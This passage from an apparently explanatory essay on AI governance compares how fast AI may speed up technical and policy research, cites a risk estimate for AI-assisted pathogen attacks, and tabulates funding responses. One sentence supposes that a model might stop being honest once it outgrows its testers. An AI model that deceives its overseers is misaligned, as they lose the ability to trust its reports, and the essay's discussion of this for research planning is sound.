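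Better tests would not settle policy by themselves, because turning a test result into an estimate of risk takes further work. For example, in a GovAI study, Luca Righetti considered a scenario in which AI let an additional 10% of science graduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. Using past cases and expert judgement, Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave similar median estimates, but all were very uncertain.

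A minister could compare those deaths with the cost of a safeguard, but couldn't make that comparison with only a score on a biology test. Governance researchers need technical results to answer such questions, but they can develop the method before the results arrive. Other questions depend much less on new tools. A government can study how to tax capital or whom to hold liable without knowing how to inspect a chip.

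### How AI changes the gap

Because AI has advanced fastest on work that a computer can check, it may speed up technical research more. The effect on a whole project depends on how much of it AI can accelerate. If AI makes a share $s$ of the work $k$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - s + s/k}$$

In a hypothetical case, coding and experiments take up 70% of a technical project, and data analysis takes up 20% of a policy project. If AI does those parts ten times faster, the technical project becomes 2.7 times as fast and the policy project only 1.2 times as fast. But some technical safety work is also hard to check. For example, no experiment today can prove that a model will stay honest once it is far more capable than its testers.

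AI can help policy researchers with more than data analysis. If reading and drafting took up another 30% of the policy project and AI doubled the speed of both, the whole project would be 1.5 times as fast. A doubling is within the range of gains in the legal trial. In a small example of this kind of help, an AI model read all 1,534 UN submissions and its results showed the weakness of the keyword search, but people still had to argue about what counted as an existential risk.

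The other half of the imagined project is interviews, negotiation and winning people's trust. Segerie expects AI to automate research but not consensus, so political will would become an even tighter bottleneck as proposals became easier to produce. AI could help negotiators translate drafts or find terms that both sides might accept, but it can't consent on a government's behalf. A legislature that receives ten times as many proposals also has no more time to debate them. If AI speeds up the development of AI more than it speeds up either kind of safety research, both kinds will fall further behind even while they improve.

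### What to fund and what to study

The explanations call for different responses, so a funder who simply pays for more governance papers could miss the actual problem.

| If the main cause is | A funder should | A new researcher should |
|---|---|---|
| Technical founders and funders | Hire grantmakers who know law and economics | Also apply to ordinary social science funders |
| Slow feedback | Pay for longer projects with early checks | Publish forecasts of what a new law will do |
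| Doubts in universities | Endow posts in law and economics departments | Build a reputation in an established discipline |
| Companies' control of information | Support outside assessors and disclosure rules | Work for a regulator or an assessor |
| Private discussion | Pay experts to review documents for safe release | Find a mentor who has access |
| Hope of a technical solution | Fund work on problems that safe AI would leave | Study incomes or the concentration of power |
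| Lack of political will | Fund advocates and track whether officials act | Learn to brief officials |
| Missing technical tools | Fund tests and verification | Work with engineers |

The case for better access to company information is the strongest at present. GovAI's account and METR's experience both support it, and the same information would help technical researchers, regulators and advocates. The case for university posts is the least tested, so a funder could start with one or two posts and see whether they attract people who would otherwise have studied something else.

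Moving researchers into advocacy deserves more caution. Segerie cites an estimate of about 203 researchers and 56 advocates in American AI governance and would like roughly equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher. If total staff stayed the same, about 73 researchers, more than a third, would have to become advocates to make the numbers equal. Some would be bad at advocacy, and the research they left unfinished might include the bargain that Friedman says is missing. Hiring advocates from other fields would avoid that loss. GovAI is trialling something similar, a fellowship track for people with experience in communications, issue advocacy and management.
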